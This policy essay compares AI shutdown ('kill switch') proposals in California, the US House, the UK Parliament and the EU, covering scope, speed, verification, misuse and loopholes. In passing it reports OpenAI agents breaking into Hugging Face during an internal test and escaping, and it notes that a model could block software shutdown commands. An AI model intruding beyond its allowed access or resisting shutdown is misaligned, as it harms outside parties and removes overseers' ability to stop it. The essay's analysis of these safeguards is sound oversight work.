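In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability before training any model that would cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a model's size and cost were poor indicators of its danger.

Two years later, Newsom himself asked for a switch. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to advise on several changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models that an independent organisation would continually verify. The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, drew on a panel of four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it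 recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

No Californian law yet contains these recommendations. Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

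Representative Ted Lieu introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Congress has not passed the bill.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His clause, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), lists 11 other supporters, including Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. The Commons debated it on 16 June. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that peers called for a similar power in September. The government rejected the idea on 11 September.

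The government then tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed regulations and a consultation will follow. The bill is not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November and that the Lords will consider the bill again on 7 December.

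Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which is already law, requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to let a human overseer interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

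### Who would have to stop what

The European button stops an application, not the model behind it. If a hospital pressed the button on its high-risk triage system, the triage would stop, but every replica of the model serving other customers would keep running. This suits a system that is malfunctioning in one place but would do little about a dangerous model.

The House bill covers companies that meet three conditions. They operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, or something that incorporates such a system. They offer it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. Together with their affiliates, they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security, through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would revise these definitions within 90 days and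 then every year.

Such a company would have to be able to stop inference, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The bill lists inference separately from access, which improves on the June 2026 order, because Anthropic could comply with that order without halting any replicas. Unlike S.B. 1047, which specified what a full shutdown included, the bill does not define "shut down".

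Throttling is optional under the bill, though it is often counted among the bill's duties. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider a graduated system that includes slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, or moving work to a backup system or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. After considering both, it could decide to require none of these intermediate steps.

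The definition depends on whether a company operates and sells a model, even if another company developed it, so a cloud company that earns enough from another developer's model might also be covered. The definition would not cover a landlord, a utility, or the mid-sized firm in the Brown University example, which ran its agent privately on leased machines.

Sobel's clause would have let a minister direct the shutdown of a datacentre, or of an AI system in it, and required datacentre operators to install whatever equipment they needed to comply. It would have covered a rogue agent in rented space even if the agent's owner refused to cooperate, but only at sites in Britain. The House bill instead applies to the company, so it could cover replicas that an American developer runs abroad.

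| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's clause | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies that sell access to the costliest models | Datacentre operators | AI developers |
| What they must stop | Inference, access or the whole model | An AI system or a whole datacentre | A dangerous model |
| When officials can order it | After a covered incident | During a compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act |
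| How they would know it works | Audit after an order | Regular exercises | Demonstrations and independent checks |

Models that a company uses only internally are a difficult case for both texts. Sobel's clause applies to AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which would leave out most internal models. The House bill would probably cover the unreleased models of a company that already sells a large one, but its definitions exclude most incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Under the bill, red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped. OpenAI could reply that the test was "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

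### How fast

Neither the House bill nor Sobel's clause sets a time limit for the halt. Under the House bill, a company that receives an order must preserve the weights, notify users and confirm that it has complied "as soon as practicable". That might mean minutes for a model served from one company's sites and most of a day for one spread across several clouds. Regulators could add a time limit later, and they would probably need several, because blocking an account takes much less time than emptying a building.

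Deadlines for telling the government about an incident are firmer. The House bill would allow 15 days. California's report recommends cutting the state's limit for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The British bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, though its rules cover cyber incidents at regulated organisations, including datacentre operators.

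This difference could have mattered in the July incident. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its first alert about the agents on 27 June. If staff had recognised a reportable incident that day, a 48-hour limit would have expired on 29 June and a 15-day limit on 12 July, one day before Hugging Face cut the intruders off. Both periods begin only when the company becomes aware of the incident, so they may never begin if a team dismisses the alert.

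### What counts as proof

Under the House bill, the government would check a shutdown only after ordering one. The company would confirm that it had complied, and officials would verify this through an audit, data from the machines, an inspection or another forensic review. This is a sensible way to catch a false report, but it would not reveal a broken switch before an emergency, and the bill does not require drills.

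A further weakness of the timetable is that companies could spend three months building shutdown switches before the government publishes standards for how to shut a model down. The department would have to issue its binding rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but it would have 180 days to publish the standards, which would be voluntary.

A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules in general and up to $20 million a day for breaking the provisions on emergency orders. The higher fine is about 15 times the average daily revenue from the model for a company at the $500 million threshold, but only about a seventh of it for a company earning $50 billion a year.

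But the bill also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault that staff find in a routine test. Read literally, the exception could also cover a switch that failed during a disaster, if engineers repaired it within that time. Congress could prevent this by limiting the exception to defects that a company finds and reports before it receives an order.

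Sobel's clause is much closer to how engineers treat safety equipment. Ministers would have had to require suitable equipment, secure channels for receiving orders, and regular exercises to ensure that staff could receive and carry out an order. Breaking these requirements would have been a criminal offence. The clause left the details to regulations, including whether an exercise means opening a real breaker or just answering a message. The secure channels would have made it harder for an impostor to shut down a healthy site, a risk that the House bill does not address.

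California's approach depends on independent verifiers, but the state is still setting up a system to approve them. Newsom's order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures, so approved verifiers may not start checking switches until the second half of that year. Their independence is also in question. Lost Coast Outpost quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling state senators that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they want to keep working with. Its report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators itself instead of letting companies hire them.

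### Who could misuse the power

Anyone who could stop any large model would also have power over everyone who uses it. The June order showed why companies worry about this, since the government gave Anthropic no details of its concern.

The House bill sets a fairly low bar for using the power. Some of its triggers are serious, such as conduct that the developer did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. But a "loss-of-control scenario" also counts, and that includes any case outside testing in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that changes a safety restriction without permission could qualify even if it did no harm. Early action is useful when a model is dangerous, but models often misbehave in small ways. The main protection against overreaction is that the department's response must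 be proportionate to the incident.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force during the review. The department would then have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. A company that ignored an order it thought mistaken could therefore run up as much as $140 million in fines before the department had to reply. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. The department would have to report its reasons to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for that either.

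It makes sense to keep an order in force during the seven-day appeal, because a dangerous model could do its damage in that time. But the same rule would let an official take a safe service offline for a week, and the bill sets no expiry date for orders. Having orders expire after a short period unless a judge lets the department continue them would limit this abuse without delaying the initial shutdown.

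Sobel's clause would have set a higher bar by requiring the minister to have reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped cause a compromise of important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life. Parliament would have received the reasons within seven days. The clause would have let the High Court vary or cancel requirements and order compensation, but only where officials had used their enforcement powers against an operator suspected of breaking the rules. An operator that obeyed at once would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review. A better draft would compensate operators that comply with a mistaken order, because those are the operators the government most wants to encourage.

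The British government's own amendment has drawn similar criticism. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She also complains that the government introduced it at the last main stage for amendments, leaving perhaps one day for scrutiny. More broadly, she worries that Britain depends on foreign models, and cites research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the US.

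### Is a national switch worth having?

Supporters of a last-resort power want the government to be able to intervene when an AI system run from a datacentre could cause large-scale harm. OpenAI's slow response in July strengthens their case. A company may also refuse to act, be unreachable, or not know that its model is responsible. An official with a rehearsed procedure could then save hours. The drills would be useful even if nobody ever gave an order, because they would expose faults that also affect the company's own switch.

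The British government objects that blocking dangerous models inside Britain would do little if they remained available or were being developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report. The headline of Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) makes the same point more bluntly about superintelligences "created in the US". The objection is largely right about a model that British customers reach through an overseas API, because shutting every datacentre in Britain would not halt its replicas abroad. An agent running in Virginia could go on attacking British hospitals.

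But blocking access to a model is different from shutting down the machines that run it. When the replicas are in Britain, a British order can stop them, and it may be the fastest way to do so if the owner is abroad or uncooperative. Such an order could reach many machines. Sobel told the Commons that Greater London is Europe's largest datacentre market, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The government's argument therefore shows that a national switch would be incomplete, but it could still be useful. A country that hosts few accelerators has less reason to build such a switch.

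Ministers have also sought ways to act against foreign systems. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let a minister order providers of essential services to stop using or disable a supplier's product, wherever the supplier is based.

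Such an order could disconnect a British bank or power company from a dangerous model within whatever "reasonable period" the minister set. It would apply to the deployer, so the model would keep running for everyone else. Ministers would first have to specify in regulations which organisations they could direct. For a country that imports most of its AI, this may be the more useful power in many emergencies, but it can't replace a circuit breaker in a British datacentre.

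California has a stronger position because several of the largest developers are headquartered there. A state order to a company's managers could stop replicas in other states and countries if the company runs them itself. The order would apply when a company had refused to contain its system, so officials would first have to establish that it had refused. They could lose hours arguing, as they did with Anthropic in June.

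### What the texts leave open

Neither the House bill nor Sobel's clause mentions the batteries and generators that can keep AI hardware running after grid power is cut. Sobel's clause requires suitable equipment, so the regulations could have addressed backup power by specifying breakers downstream of the batteries. Under the House bill, a company could comply using only software commands, which a model might be able to block.

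Under the House bill, an order goes to "the covered entity at issue". Since Amazon and Google run some of Claude's replicas themselves, officials might need to send each of them a separate order. The bill does not require developers to keep a list of who runs their models or to have contracts that oblige partners to stop. A partner that earned less than $500 million from the model might have no duty under the bill. If an order went to a single datacentre, failover could move the work to another site before anyone noticed.

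**Copies of the weights.** The House bill requires a company to preserve the weights after an order but not to lock them. The company would be in breach only after an engineer or an automatic recovery system had loaded the same file again. Sobel's clause would have kept a datacentre closed until its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent a recurrence, but it would not have stopped anyone from loading the weights at a different datacentre.

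Regulators could settle most of these points without new legislation, since the House bill leaves the technical requirements to a rule that the department would revise every year. A rule could require an inventory of replicas and a key service that blocks release of the weights after an order. Ninety days is probably enough time to write such a rule but not to rewire a large datacentre, so the first version would need later deadlines for the physical work. No rule under the bill could reach a stolen copy, because its holder would have no licence or reported revenue and would not intend to comply.
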